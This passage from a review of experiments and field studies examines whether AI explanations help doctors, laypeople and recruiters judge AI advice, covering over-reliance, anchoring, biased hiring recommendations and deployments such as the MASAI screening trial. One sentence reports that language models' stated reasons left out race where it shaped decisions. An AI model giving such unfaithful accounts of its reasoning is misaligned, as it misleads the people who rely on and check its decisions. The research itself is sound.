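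In the spring of 2024, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles in 12 photographs were melanomas or harmless. All of them saw the model's prediction and its confidence. Three groups also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation, and a fourth saw no explanation. The model was right about ten of the 12 photographs for every participant, so the format of the explanation could not affect the accuracy of the advice. This avoids the main weakness of the radiology experiment.

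A separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote the explanations. The researchers gave it the photograph and the diagnosis, right or wrong, and told it to explain the diagnosis briefly, listing only signs it was certain of. The explanations therefore justified another model's answer, and nothing in the procedure ensured that they reflected how that model had reached it.

Advice raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The effect depended heavily on whether the advice was right:

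| Shown with the prediction | Change when the model was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Written explanations had the largest effects, both positive and negative. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the model was wrong. If *p* is the share of cases the model gets right, the two effects cancel when 4.8*p* = 6.5(1 − *p*), or *p* = 0.58. On these figures, written explanations would raise the public's average accuracy with any model that is right more than 58% of the time, even though they make people more likely to accept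 its errors.

Written explanations widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice by 11.3 points (P = 0.032), although neither of the two differences that make up this change was significant alone.

The average also combines unequal effects on harmless moles and melanomas. Across all formats, advice raised accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles, which meant fewer false alarms, but by only 0.5 points on melanomas. The melanoma gain could easily be chance, so advice did not clearly help people find more cancers.

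The text was persuasive even when it was poor. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the model was right but the explanation was rated low in quality, people gained about nine points more from text than from similar images and about 11 more than from heat maps. In one case where the model misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma, the text said that the mole's two halves did not match. The mole was somewhat irregular, so a reader could confirm the statement from the photograph and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

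### Primary care physicians and skin disease

The physicians had a much harder task. Between June and September 2024, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. Most showed one of four conditions, including Lyme disease and a skin lymphoma (a cancer of the immune system). The researchers expected the model to be right about 79% of the time on the photographs they chose.

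Without advice, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and a prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7, the smallest gain of the four formats. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone.

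This is true of the averages, but the difference of 8.1 points was not significant (P = 0.268), with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same averages for the published article and reports that the difference isn't significant. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that written explanations harm physicians' performance, but it makes a large benefit unlikely on this task.

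Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians resisted wrong advice, because it hardly changed their accuracy. But the physicians were right about only one photograph in nine, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the model's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, yet her score stays the same. The non-experts started at 70%, so following wrong advice would have lowered their accuracy a lot. The radiology experiment was a better test because it directly measured how often people gave the model's wrong answer.

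The researchers tried to allow for the difference in difficulty by giving 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. Participants counted as "deferential" if they were right about some photographs but never about one that the model got wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (P = 0.037).

This measure does not distinguish obedience from ignorance. Suppose a physician ignores the model and is right 11.5% of the time. If the model is wrong about two photographs, she has a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of being wrong about both too, so she will probably be counted as deferential. Medical students may know less without being more obedient. The same problem affects the finding that deferential non-experts were less accurate before they saw any advice (65.8%, against 72.5% for the others), since less skilled people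 are less likely to be right when the model is wrong.

Written explanations appeared to help physicians in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without advice (P = 0.018). A physician who recognizes when she may be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist, so this could matter even if her first diagnosis is no better. But for the public, written explanations made confidence a worse guide when the model was wrong.

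### Text combined with heat maps

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser et al., 2024) tested 85 healthcare practitioners on chest X-rays with written explanations, heat maps or both. Written explanations led to significant over-reliance, and adding a heat map reduced it. This is evidence against the claim that medical training protects people from persuasive text.

They also found that an explanation's usefulness depended on whether it and the advice were both right or both wrong. For example, if a model wrongly diagnoses pneumonia and its explanation describes a shadow that is not on the X-ray, a clinician can look for the shadow and reject the diagnosis. If the explanation instead correctly describes an old, harmless scar, the wrong diagnosis may be more convincing. A false explanation for a correct diagnosis may make the clinician doubt it.

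A wrong explanation can warn clinicians only if they notice the error, and it did not always warn the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment. Those with the list followed a wrong first item 80% of the time when its explanation was also wrong, compared with 63% when the explanation was correct.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Xu and colleagues also tested whether people should make a diagnosis before seeing the advice. They randomly assigned about half the participants to give a diagnosis, see the advice and then revise their answer. The others saw the advice with the photograph from the start, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden.

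The order made no significant difference to final accuracy. The two groups differed by 0.5 points among the public (P = 0.650) and 2.0 points among physicians (P = 0.572). The confidence interval for the public rules out a difference of more than about three points in either direction, but the interval for physicians is wide enough to include a difference of nine points.

People may have deferred more when they saw the advice first. Among the public, the share of deferential participants was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, though the differences were not significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group with written explanations. But the 153 physicians were split among eight combinations of format and order, with about 19 in each, so that increase amounts to three or four people.

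The preprint's abstract nevertheless says that showing advice first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the model was wrong. The published article's abstract, which appears in Stanford University's *All Publications*, fits the evidence better. It says only that showing advice first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", a tendency to stick to the first answer one sees.

Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary evidence from a 2015 trial by Kostopoulou and colleagues. Family doctors in the trial became more accurate when they saw suggested diagnoses before forming their own, but later suggestions helped very little. People can anchor on their own first idea as well as on a model's.

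The best order therefore depends partly on the model's accuracy. Judging first should help people resist wrong advice, which raises *r*, but it may also make them less willing to accept right advice, which lowers *a*. With a model that is right 90% of the time, each point lost from *a* lowers team accuracy by 0.9 points, and *r* would have to rise by nine points to make up for it. With a model that is right half the time, *r* would have to rise by only one point. A clinic might still prefer its doctors to judge first, to maintain their skills and to see how often the model's advice changes their minds.

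### Reasons for the disagreement

| | Radiology experiment | Skin-disease experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | Radiologists with 13.6 years' medical experience on average | Primary care physicians with 6 years' practice on average |
| Accuracy without advice | About 62–68%, judging by the other published figures | 11.5% |
| Accuracy of the advice | 75% for short answers, 80% for step-by-step reasoning | About 79% in every format |
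| Source of the explanation | The model that made the diagnosis | GPT-4V, given another model's diagnosis |
| Order | One answer, with the advice available | Own answer first, then a revised one |
| Effect of the longer explanation | +7.2 points | −8.1 points |

The last row compares step-by-step reasoning with the short answer in radiology, and a written explanation with the prediction alone in dermatology. The order listed for the skin-disease experiment is the one followed by physicians who judged before seeing the advice, because the reported gains compare their answers before and after it.

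The two effects differ by 15.3 points, with a standard error of roughly 7.3 points estimated from the confidence intervals. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 4% of the time. But if 4.6 points of the radiologists' gain came from the extra case that GPT-4 got right, the gap shrinks to 10.7 points, which could well be chance. The simplest explanation for much of the difference is therefore that the advice was not equally accurate.

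Expertise most plausibly explains any real difference that remains. A radiologist who reads that a mass in the eye and growths in the liver suggest melanoma can check the scans for both and knows how often they occur together. A primary care physician who rarely sees skin lymphoma may be unable to judge whether a patch of red skin is typical of it. Specialists also improved in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, where explanations raised 76 dermatologists' balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7% (P = 0.013).

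In Zewe's article, the lead author, Orson Xu, explains the role of expertise differently, saying that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the model against their training, while non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion. His account is reasonable for doctors who know the condition, but these physicians were wrong about nearly nine photographs in ten, so many of them probably had no sound diagnosis to compare with the model's. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes deference as conditional on circumstances and says that whether it is appropriate depends on the quality of the advice.

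The source and style of the text may also matter. The radiologists read connected reasoning about symptoms and scans, while the physicians read short bullet points about a single photograph. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have given the text a confident tone. There is little reason to think that the order of presentation explains much, because it had no significant effect on final accuracy, although physicians who had already committed to a diagnosis may have been less open to an argument for another one.

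To settle the question, researchers would have to show every group the same diagnosis and vary only the explanation. Clinicians could see the diagnosis alone, with a brief reason, or with full step-by-step reasoning, and half of each group could judge the case before seeing any of this. Specialists and generalists would need to work on the same moderately difficult cases, so that a drop in accuracy could be detected in both groups. The researchers should record each clinician's diagnosis as well as whether it was right.

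Such an experiment would have to be much larger than either of these. Judging by how much the radiologists' scores varied, about 95 specialists per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between two formats. It would take about 350 per group to detect a difference of 2.6 points, which is roughly what remains of the radiologists' gain after allowing for the extra correct case. The experiment should also use a current model, since both of these tested explanations from GPT-4-generation models. A newer model would probably be right more often, so clinicians would get less practice at catching its mistakes.

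## Experiments with recruiters and resumes

No test shows whether a recruiter picked the best applicant, and employers filling the same job look for different things. Researchers therefore measure narrower outcomes, such as whether HR managers understand a ranking, whether recruiters follow wrong advice, or whether they favor one racial group. Several of these experiments did not test explanations. In those that did, explanations sometimes improved people's opinion of a tool but rarely helped them recognize its mistakes.

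### Ways to score a hiring decision

Researchers can write resumes so that one applicant clearly fits the job description better than another, and count a preference for the weaker applicant as an error. This works for formal requirements such as a degree or fluent English, but real recruiters also weigh things that no checklist covers. A recruiter who rejects an applicant who meets the formal requirements because he left each of his last four jobs within a year may be making a good decision, but the researchers would count it as an error.

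Researchers can also track what happens to applicants later. In a field experiment with 36,862 people, AI-assisted interviews raised the share of candidates who passed the final round by 20 percentage points. Passing the final round is probably a better sign of ability than a recruiter's first impression of a resume, though it still depends on an interviewer's opinion.

Qiu and Wang (2024), in *The Impact of AI-assistance on Recruitment Judgment*, registered a trial at the University of Michigan to test how recruiters judge applicants who used AI to write their cover letters, or who seem to have done so. It does not test advice to recruiters or explanations of that advice. Applicants for a research assistant's job would complete a small research task, and recruiters would earn more if their ratings matched the applicants' results. The plan was for 200 HR professionals and 50 doctoral students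 to judge six applicants each. The registry gave an end date of May 2026, but its last update, in July 2025, still described the trial as in development and reported no results.

*Labor market signals* (2026) describes two completed field experiments on a similar question. Language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. When recruiters learned that applicants were using language models, they placed more value on good letters written by people. Knowing how applicants might have produced their letters is different, however, from understanding why software ranked someone ninth.

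### HR managers' understanding of a ranking

Kalff and Simbeck measured understanding, not the quality of decisions, among 410 HR managers working in Germany. Each manager first saw the rebuilt dashboard without explanations, then a version with one of three additions: a list of features that mattered to the ranking, a "What if?" box with counterfactual explanations, or a summary of the tool's general ranking criteria. For each version, the managers judged five statements, such as "The person in second place has more suitable skills", by answering yes, no or "you can't tell". Someone who guessed would get about 1.7 of the five right on average.

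The managers also rated their own knowledge of AI, for instance whether they could explain how AI applications make decisions. Kalff and Simbeck used these ratings to divide the managers into three groups. The table gives the average number of correct answers without and then with the explanation, and an asterisk marks a significant change.

| Explanation | Low AI literacy | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
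| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35* |
| What if? | 2.93 → 2.36* | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17* | 2.68 → 2.20* | 2.48 → 2.04* |

The ranking criteria lowered scores most consistently, by about half a point in each of three groups, perhaps because a list of criteria makes a dashboard look more informative than it is. Managers may then answer "yes" or "no" when they should say they can't tell. Fatigue may also have contributed, because everyone saw the explained version second and no control group saw the plain dashboard twice. But fatigue should also have lowered scores in the three groups of managers who saw the important features, and two of those groups improved.

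The harm from counterfactuals is less certain. With nine comparisons, there is a 37% chance that at least one will look significant by luck alone (1 − 0.95⁹), and the p-value for the fall from 2.93 to 2.36 was 0.031, not far below the 0.05 threshold. Kalff and Simbeck suggest that counterfactuals are demanding because the reader has to reason about something that did not happen. If they are right, rejected applicants might also struggle with the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

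The large gain from important features is also hard to interpret. All the managers first saw the same plain dashboard, so the three high-literacy groups should have started with similar scores. Those who went on to see important features scored 1.98, barely better than guessing, while the other two groups scored 2.29 and 2.48. Kalff and Simbeck say the difference may be due to random variation. An unusually low first score tends to be followed by a higher one even if nothing has changed. Measured from the average of the other two groups, the gain would be about 1.0 instead of 1.4. That is still a big improvement, and the group's second score, 3.35, was the highest in the experiment.

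The managers also rated the dashboard's trustworthiness, clarity and usefulness on a five-point scale. Average ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points with each kind of explanation, but the increases were not significant among managers with low AI literacy. Overall, managers rated the dashboard higher when it showed ranking criteria, even though they understood it less well, so a vendor who relied on customer satisfaction might add the feature that harmed understanding most.

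On the plain dashboard, managers who rated their knowledge of AI highest got fewer answers right than those who rated it lowest. Kalff and Simbeck see this as a sign of overconfidence.

### Professionals who followed wrong advice

Other researchers studied hiring choices, since a manager can misread a dashboard and still hire the right person. In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) gave a description of an HR manager's job and two resumes to 694 French professionals who screen applications. One applicant fit the description, and the other fell clearly short in experience, education, languages and management skills. Some participants got no advice, while others got a recommendation from the head of a recruitment agency or from software. None of the recommendations came with a detailed explanation of how the software ranked the applicants.

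| Advice | Ranked the better applicant first |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Human expert, right | about 74% |
| Human expert, wrong | 60% |
| Software, right | about 68% |
| Software, wrong | 45% |

The two approximate figures follow from the published totals. Wrong advice from the software led most of these professionals to prefer the weaker applicant, while wrong advice from the human expert had little effect. Yet participants said they trusted the expert more, by 0.44 points on a nine-point scale.

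Correct advice from the software raised accuracy by about 4 points compared with no advice, and incorrect advice lowered it by about 20. On those figures, the software would have to be right about five times in six for its advice to do more good than harm. This threshold is very rough because the experiment used only one pair of resumes and the 4-point gain could be due to chance.

Participants had to answer questions about the differences between the resumes before ranking them, so inattention doesn't explain the result well. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux suggest that some people may have thought the software had detected something they had missed. An explanation could help with that worry. For example, a recruiter who learned that the software favored one applicant for her French, but saw that the other spoke it better, would have less reason to defer to the software.

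Five German-language experiments published in 2024 also used resumes with a predetermined right answer. Participants decided whether each of 16 applicants met a list of criteria for head of quality management at a car company. Half of the applicants met them, and the advice, when given, was right for 12 of the 16. In one experiment, the participants were 242 HR employees, most of them in recruiting, who had 45 seconds per resume. They did no better with advice than without it, whether the advice supposedly came from a person or from AI.

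Across all five experiments, people followed correct advice in about half of their decisions and wrong advice in about a tenth. Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, they followed roughly 40% of the wrong advice. People without advice were wrong about 30% of the time, so over-reliance explains only part of that 40%. People given advice also ignored much of it when it was correct. Accepting every recommendation would have made them right 75% of the time, while the groups without advice averaged between 68% and 73%.

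### Effort and the quality of the AI

Recruiters may follow a good model without reading the resume because reading takes effort. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* in the early 2020s by hiring 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applicants each for a software engineering job. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a mathematics test. He told the recruiters to judge only mathematical ability and used the test results as the correct answers.

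One group worked without AI, and the others received recommendations that were correct about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI would be and practiced with feedback before the 32 decisions that counted. They had to click to open each part of an application, so Dell'Acqua could record how much they read. Recruiters with the 85% AI were less accurate than those with the 75% AI, spent less time on each applicant and were more likely to accept the recommendation automatically. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

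Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's claim in *Co-Intelligence* that recruiters in the experiment who had the better AI made worse decisions than those with no AI. In his own summary of the results, Dell'Acqua compares only better AI with worse AI. An employer who read Mollick's version might wrongly conclude that the experiment was evidence against using any AI.

Dell'Acqua also gives a simple model of why better AI can lead to worse decisions. The AI assigns an applicant a score *s* between 0 and 1. If *q* is the share of applicants who are suitable and *k* is the AI's precision, the probability that this applicant is suitable is

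$$P = \frac{s^{k-1}q}{s^{k-1}q + (1-s)^{k-1}(1-q)}$$

A *k* of 1 means the score is worthless, and higher values mean it is more informative. The recruiter can also study the application, which takes effort *C* but always reveals the right answer. This is worthwhile only if *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*, because outside that range the score leaves too little doubt to justify the effort.

Suppose half the applicants are suitable, the score is 0.7 and the effort of studying an application is worth 0.1. If the AI's precision is 2, *P* is 0.70, so the recruiter studies the application and decides correctly. If the precision is 4, *P* is 0.93. She would then be right 93% of the time using the score alone, which is better for her than being certain but losing 0.1 to the effort, so she doesn't study the application. The more precise AI therefore lowers the accuracy of her decision from 100% to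 93%.

Without advice, the French professionals chose the better of two resumes only 64% of the time, so the assumption that careful reading always gives the right answer is optimistic. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that it is a simplification and expects the same tension to arise if effort improves accuracy without guaranteeing the right answer.

He did not test explanations, but his model suggests how they could affect how much a recruiter reads. An explanation that pointed to the relevant line of a resume might halve the effort of checking to 0.05. The recruiter would then read the application even when *P* was 0.93. A persuasive paragraph that did not make checking easier might make her surer of the recommendation, and she would read less. This is close to Fok and Weld's view that an explanation helps to the extent that it makes an answer quicker to verify.

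### Explained advice about resumes

Three of the five German-language experiments compared AI advice that included an explanation with the same kind of advice without one. The participants were students, and between a quarter and a half of them had some experience in HR. In the first, 328 students had a minute for each resume, and the explanation colored words and phrases by their supposed importance to the AI. The second repeated this with 143 students and no time limit. In the third, 320 students saw a bar for each selection criterion, green if the applicant met it fully and red otherwise.

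None of these explanations significantly improved accuracy compared with unexplained advice, or helped people reject wrong advice. In the first experiment, students with explained advice did significantly better than students with no advice, but the advice alone could account for that.

The bars' failure is the most surprising, since they come close to what Fok and Weld recommend. A student could compare each bar with the resume and the list of criteria. If every bar was green and the AI still called the applicant unsuitable, something had to be wrong. Perhaps the students didn't make the comparison, or finding the relevant line for every criterion took as long as screening the resume themselves.

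Students who saw the bars with wrong advice were more confident in their decisions than students who had no advice. The researchers suggest that the bars made errors easier to spot, so students felt confident when they overruled the AI. But accuracy did not improve significantly, so the bars may also have made some students more confident in wrong answers.

The researchers used students here because students and HR employees had responded similarly to unexplained advice, but the two groups might respond differently to explanations. An experienced recruiter, for example, might see at once that a highlighted job title means little in the car industry. The experiment without a time limit also had fewer than 50 people per group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

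Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev (2024), in *Creating Healthy Friction*, asked whether it matters that an explanation is true to the model. They studied ten recruiters, ten company representatives who hire staff, and ten job seekers in the Netherlands. The recruiters looked for the best match between a vacancy and five candidates, and the other two groups did similar tasks. Everyone did their task twice, once with real explanations and once with explanations in which the researchers had randomly changed the importance of each reason. Adebayo and colleagues similarly scrambled a model's weights to see whether its heat maps changed, but this study tested whether people noticed the changes.

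On a scale from 0 to 3, choices averaged 1.03 with real explanations and 1.33 with random ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Only seven of the 30 people changed their choice between rounds. Both rounds offered the same five options, so many people confirmed their first answer, and the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect on accuracy.

The participants thought aloud, so their comments are more informative. Recruiters and company representatives most often chose a candidate whose past work resembled the vacancy. That experience was the most important reason in the real explanation but had below-average importance in the random one. Participants still described the experience as the model's main argument when they saw the random explanation, so they were finding their own reasons in the explanation whether or not the model had used them.

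The wording may have made this easier. ChatGPT had turned the model's numbers into text, and the real and random explanations often differed only in phrases such as "somewhat important" and "very important". Recruiters and job seekers relied mainly on the text, so they could miss the difference. Participants who used the graph noticed more, because one chain of reasons might have more than 90% of the weight in a real explanation, while the weight was spread almost evenly in a random one.

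The standard for a correct choice was also debatable. Schellingerhout and colleagues took it from a Chinese recruitment site, where the best pairing was the one that had progressed furthest, from a viewed profile to an actual match. A recruiter who preferred someone else was not necessarily wrong. Recruiters were the most skeptical group, rating their trust in the real explanations at 5.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.4 for job seekers.

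Many participants asked for explanations that quoted the vacancy and the resume side by side, such as a statement that the job requires two years of experience and the candidate has them. A recruiter could check such a statement in seconds. Schellingerhout and colleagues did not test such explanations, but they concluded that explanations should be designed to give people something to question, not to persuade them.

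### Racially biased recommendations

Researchers who study bias don't need to know the right choice if they make the applicants equally qualified. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, 528 people in the United States chose three of five candidates for an interview. They were members of an online panel, not professional recruiters, although many had some hiring experience. Two qualified candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to favor one group by choosing two people from it and one from the other.

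The recommendations were simulated. The researchers based the moderate bias toward White candidates on the behavior of three real language models, and reversed it to create a moderate bias against them. The extreme versions recommended only White candidates or none. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

| Recommendations | Share favoring White candidates | Participants who chose mostly White candidates |
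|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased toward White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against them | 26% | 25% |
| Extremely biased toward them | 100% | 90% |
| Extremely biased against them | 0% | 9% |

The often-quoted 90% figure therefore comes from the extreme versions. With the moderate bias, participants' choices matched the recommendations almost exactly. This is more worrying for employers because real tools are more likely to be moderately biased.

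These choices do not prove that participants accepted discrimination. The four candidates were about equally qualified, so following the recommendation was a reasonable way to break a tie. Participants also had little opportunity to notice a pattern, because each saw only one list with moderate bias and one with extreme bias. A tool that picked two of the four qualified candidates at random would pick both White candidates a sixth of the time. The chance of it doing so on three lists in a row would be 1 in 216, so a recruiter who saw this would have good reason to be suspicious.

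Even participants who called the AI's recommendations poor were influenced by them. They were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly White candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI recommended no White candidates. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing appeared to raise the selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes by about 13%. However, the direct comparisons between participants who took the test before choosing and those who took it afterward were not significant, so this remedy needs further testing.

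Wilson and colleagues did not give participants explanations, so their experiment shows the problem but does not test whether explanations would solve it. Written explanations might not, because Karvonen and Marks found that language models' stated reasons left out race even where it affected decisions. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, all four candidates had a good work history, so the AI could truthfully have said it recommended a candidate for that history, without mentioning the equally good candidates it passed over. A running count of recommendations by group would reveal the extreme bias within a few lists, though it would not explain any individual recommendation.

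### Highlighted words and suspicion of gender bias

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested whether explanations help people deal with bias. Participants read biographies and decided on each person's occupation with the help of a model's prediction. They were not recruiters and did not choose whom to hire, but the task is useful for studying hiring software because the biographies contain clues about both work and gender, and because an occupation, unlike "best candidate", has a right answer.

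The explanations highlighted words that had supposedly influenced the prediction. Some participants saw highlighted words related to gender, which would include pronouns such as "she", while others saw words related to the job. Gallaga reports in *When Should Humans Override AI?* that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the model when the highlighted words concerned gender, because they suspected bias. But those overrides were no more accurate than the ones made when the words concerned the job.

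Their suspicion was reasonable, but people can't tell from a highlighted pronoun whether a particular prediction is wrong. Suppose a model sorts the biographies of 50 women who are professors and 50 who are schoolteachers. It labels all the teachers correctly but mistakes ten professors for teachers, so 90 of its 100 labels are correct. The word "she" is highlighted in every biography. A suspicious reader changes 12 of the 60 "teacher" labels to "professor". If she can't tell which labels are wrong, she will correct about two mistakes and introduce about ten.

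| | Model alone | After 12 overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Professors mislabeled as teachers | 10 | 8 |
| Teachers mislabeled as professors | 0 | 10 |
| Correct labels | 90 | 82 |

By one measure the result is fairer, because fewer women who are professors are labeled as something else. An employer who cares most about that kind of mistake might accept the loss of accuracy. But the reader has become more willing to change one kind of label without getting better at recognizing errors.

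Words about the job can mislead in the opposite direction. A model may learn that "nurturing" appears more often in women's biographies and use it as a substitute for gender. If an explanation highlighted the word, it would look relevant to teaching, so the reader would have less reason to object. Gallaga reports that the team is concerned that explanations can make a system seem fair without making its decisions more accurate or equitable.

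Explanations could also address fairness directly. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested such explanations for parole decisions and found that they slightly improved performance but did not significantly reduce people's tendency to follow the model.

Another approach is to show how the model performed on similar people. In a task where participants judged people's professions from their biographies, *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) showed them two similar biographies, with the model's prediction and the person's actual profession for each. If the model was wrong about both, participants had some reason to doubt its prediction for the biography they were judging, a reason that highlighted words cannot provide. A recruiter could get the same help only if the employer had hired similar applicants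 and knew how they had done in the job.

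## Explanations at work: field studies and surveys

People in an experiment know they are being studied, and they rarely have other work waiting. Field studies observe professionals on ordinary days, when a radiologist may have three minutes for a mammogram. But none of the field studies described here randomly assigned which users received explanations, so they can show how people work with software they don't fully understand, but not whether explanations would have improved their decisions.

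### Three radiology departments

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months observing 40 radiologists in a large American teaching hospital, beginning in January 2019. They watched for more than 500 hours and took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments used neural networks, one to find lung cancer, one to find breast cancer and one to estimate "bone age", a measure of a child's skeletal maturity. In published tests, all three tools had done about as well as radiologists. The radiologists formed their own opinion first and then opened the software's result, which came without an explanation.

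| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | CT scan in thin slices | Mammograms | One X-ray of the hand |
| Software's result | Circles around suspected nodules | Shapes around suspected cancers | An age, and "normal" or "abnormal" |
| Radiologists' usual response | Examined each mark and often revised their reading | Dismissed most marks after a quick look | Did not regularly use it to revise their reading |

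In all three departments, the software usually disagreed with the radiologist, and the radiologists could not tell why. The bone-age specialists, who gave more weight to the fingers than to the wrist, wondered which bones the software relied on. One said they might disagree with it if it used the wrist.

When the lung specialists disagreed with the software, they investigated. They zoomed in on the marked spot, changed the contrast, looked up older scans and scrolled through the neighboring slices, where a blood vessel continues but a nodule ends abruptly. One radiologist checked three marks in places he had not flagged, rejected one and added the other two to his findings. The marks had led him to question his own reading, although he never learned why the software had made them.

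This fits Fok and Weld's view that people benefit from advice they can verify. A circle on a CT scan shows the radiologist where to look, and the slices usually contain enough information to decide whether the spot is a nodule. Breast radiologists could also look at the marked spot, but they found it harder to judge whether an abnormality was malignant, and a mammogram often doesn't show enough to decide. They also read images from over 100 patients a day, and after years of seeing marks on harmless tissue, they expected little from them. A bone age is a single number, so it doesn't show the radiologist what to check.

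However, the departments differed in disease, software, type of image and workload, so the comparison cannot show why the lung specialists behaved as they did. Lebovitz and colleagues also had no long-term data on patients, so they could not tell whether the breast radiologists missed cancers by ignoring the software or spared women needless biopsies. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back because of a spot that the software had not marked. A colleague judged the spot benign from the new images, so the software may have been right, but only later follow-up could confirm that.

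The radiologists wanted reasons, but some kinds of explanation would have helped them little. A heat map for a suspected breast cancer might only color the spot the software had already marked. The bone-age specialists would have gained more from learning that an estimate depended on the wrist, because they had medical grounds for giving the wrist less weight.

### Breast screening with scores and marks

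Sweden's MASAI trial provides patient outcomes, which the hospital study lacked. In 2021 and 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious places, but its output included no other explanation. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest score, and one read the rest.

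The trial's final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. They cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram but before the next screening. Radiologists missed some of these cancers, and others grew after the mammogram.

| | With AI | Ordinary screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
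| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Sensitivity is the share of all these cancers that screening found:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{\text{cancers found at screening}}{\text{cancers found at screening} + \text{interval cancers}}$$

With AI, this is 338/(338 + 82), or 80.5%. Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms were about equally common in both groups. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. Some of the extra cancers found at screening may also have been slow-growing and never have harmed the woman.

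MASAI is the strongest evidence here that a cancer-detection tool can be useful without explanations of its predictions. Neither group had explanations, so the trial doesn't show whether they would add anything. It also can't separate the effects of the marks, the scores and the decision to give the riskiest mammograms a second reader. The marks may have helped the Swedish radiologists as the circles helped the lung specialists. Unlike the breast radiologists in the American hospital, the Swedish radiologists also couldn't ignore the software entirely, because its score determined how many people read each mammogram.

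### Sepsis alerts and a heat map for pneumonia

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can kill within hours. In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022), Henry and colleagues interviewed clinicians who used a machine-learning system that warned them of possible sepsis. The clinicians could trust the alerts without a deep understanding of machine learning, relying instead on their own experience with the system, expert endorsements and evidence that it had been validated. They saw the system as a partner and made the decisions themselves.

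Interviews can show why clinicians trust an alert, but not whether that trust is justified. A separate study of the same system found that, after adjustment for differences between patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose clinician had confirmed the alert within three hours. But the study did not randomize response times, and a clinician who responds late may be busy or may have a patient whose illness is harder to recognize.

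The interviews suggest that trust can also come from repeated use, which most experiments leave out. Clinicians who get alerts every week learn how often the alerts are right and for which patients, which they could not learn from an explanation of one alert. Recruiters rarely get this kind of feedback.

In *Deployment of artificial intelligence for radiographic diagnosis of COVID-19 pneumonia*, Carlile, Hurt and colleagues describe software that produced a heat map of each chest X-ray, colored by the estimated probability of pneumonia at every point. In April and May 2020, they asked physicians in two California emergency departments about 202 X-rays. In 41 cases (20%), the physician said the heat map had contributed to a medical decision. The decision concerned treatment in 12 cases, further tests in 11 and the final diagnosis in six, and a physician could name more than one. Several physicians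 said the software had prompted them to order Covid tests, some of which came back positive.

The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* cites this deployment as evidence that physicians did not change their diagnoses after seeing heat maps. But Carlile and colleagues did not record diagnoses with and without the software, so their survey supports neither that conclusion nor a claim that patients benefited. The heat map was also the software's only output, so the physicians had no separate prediction for it to explain.

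### Recruiters and hiring software

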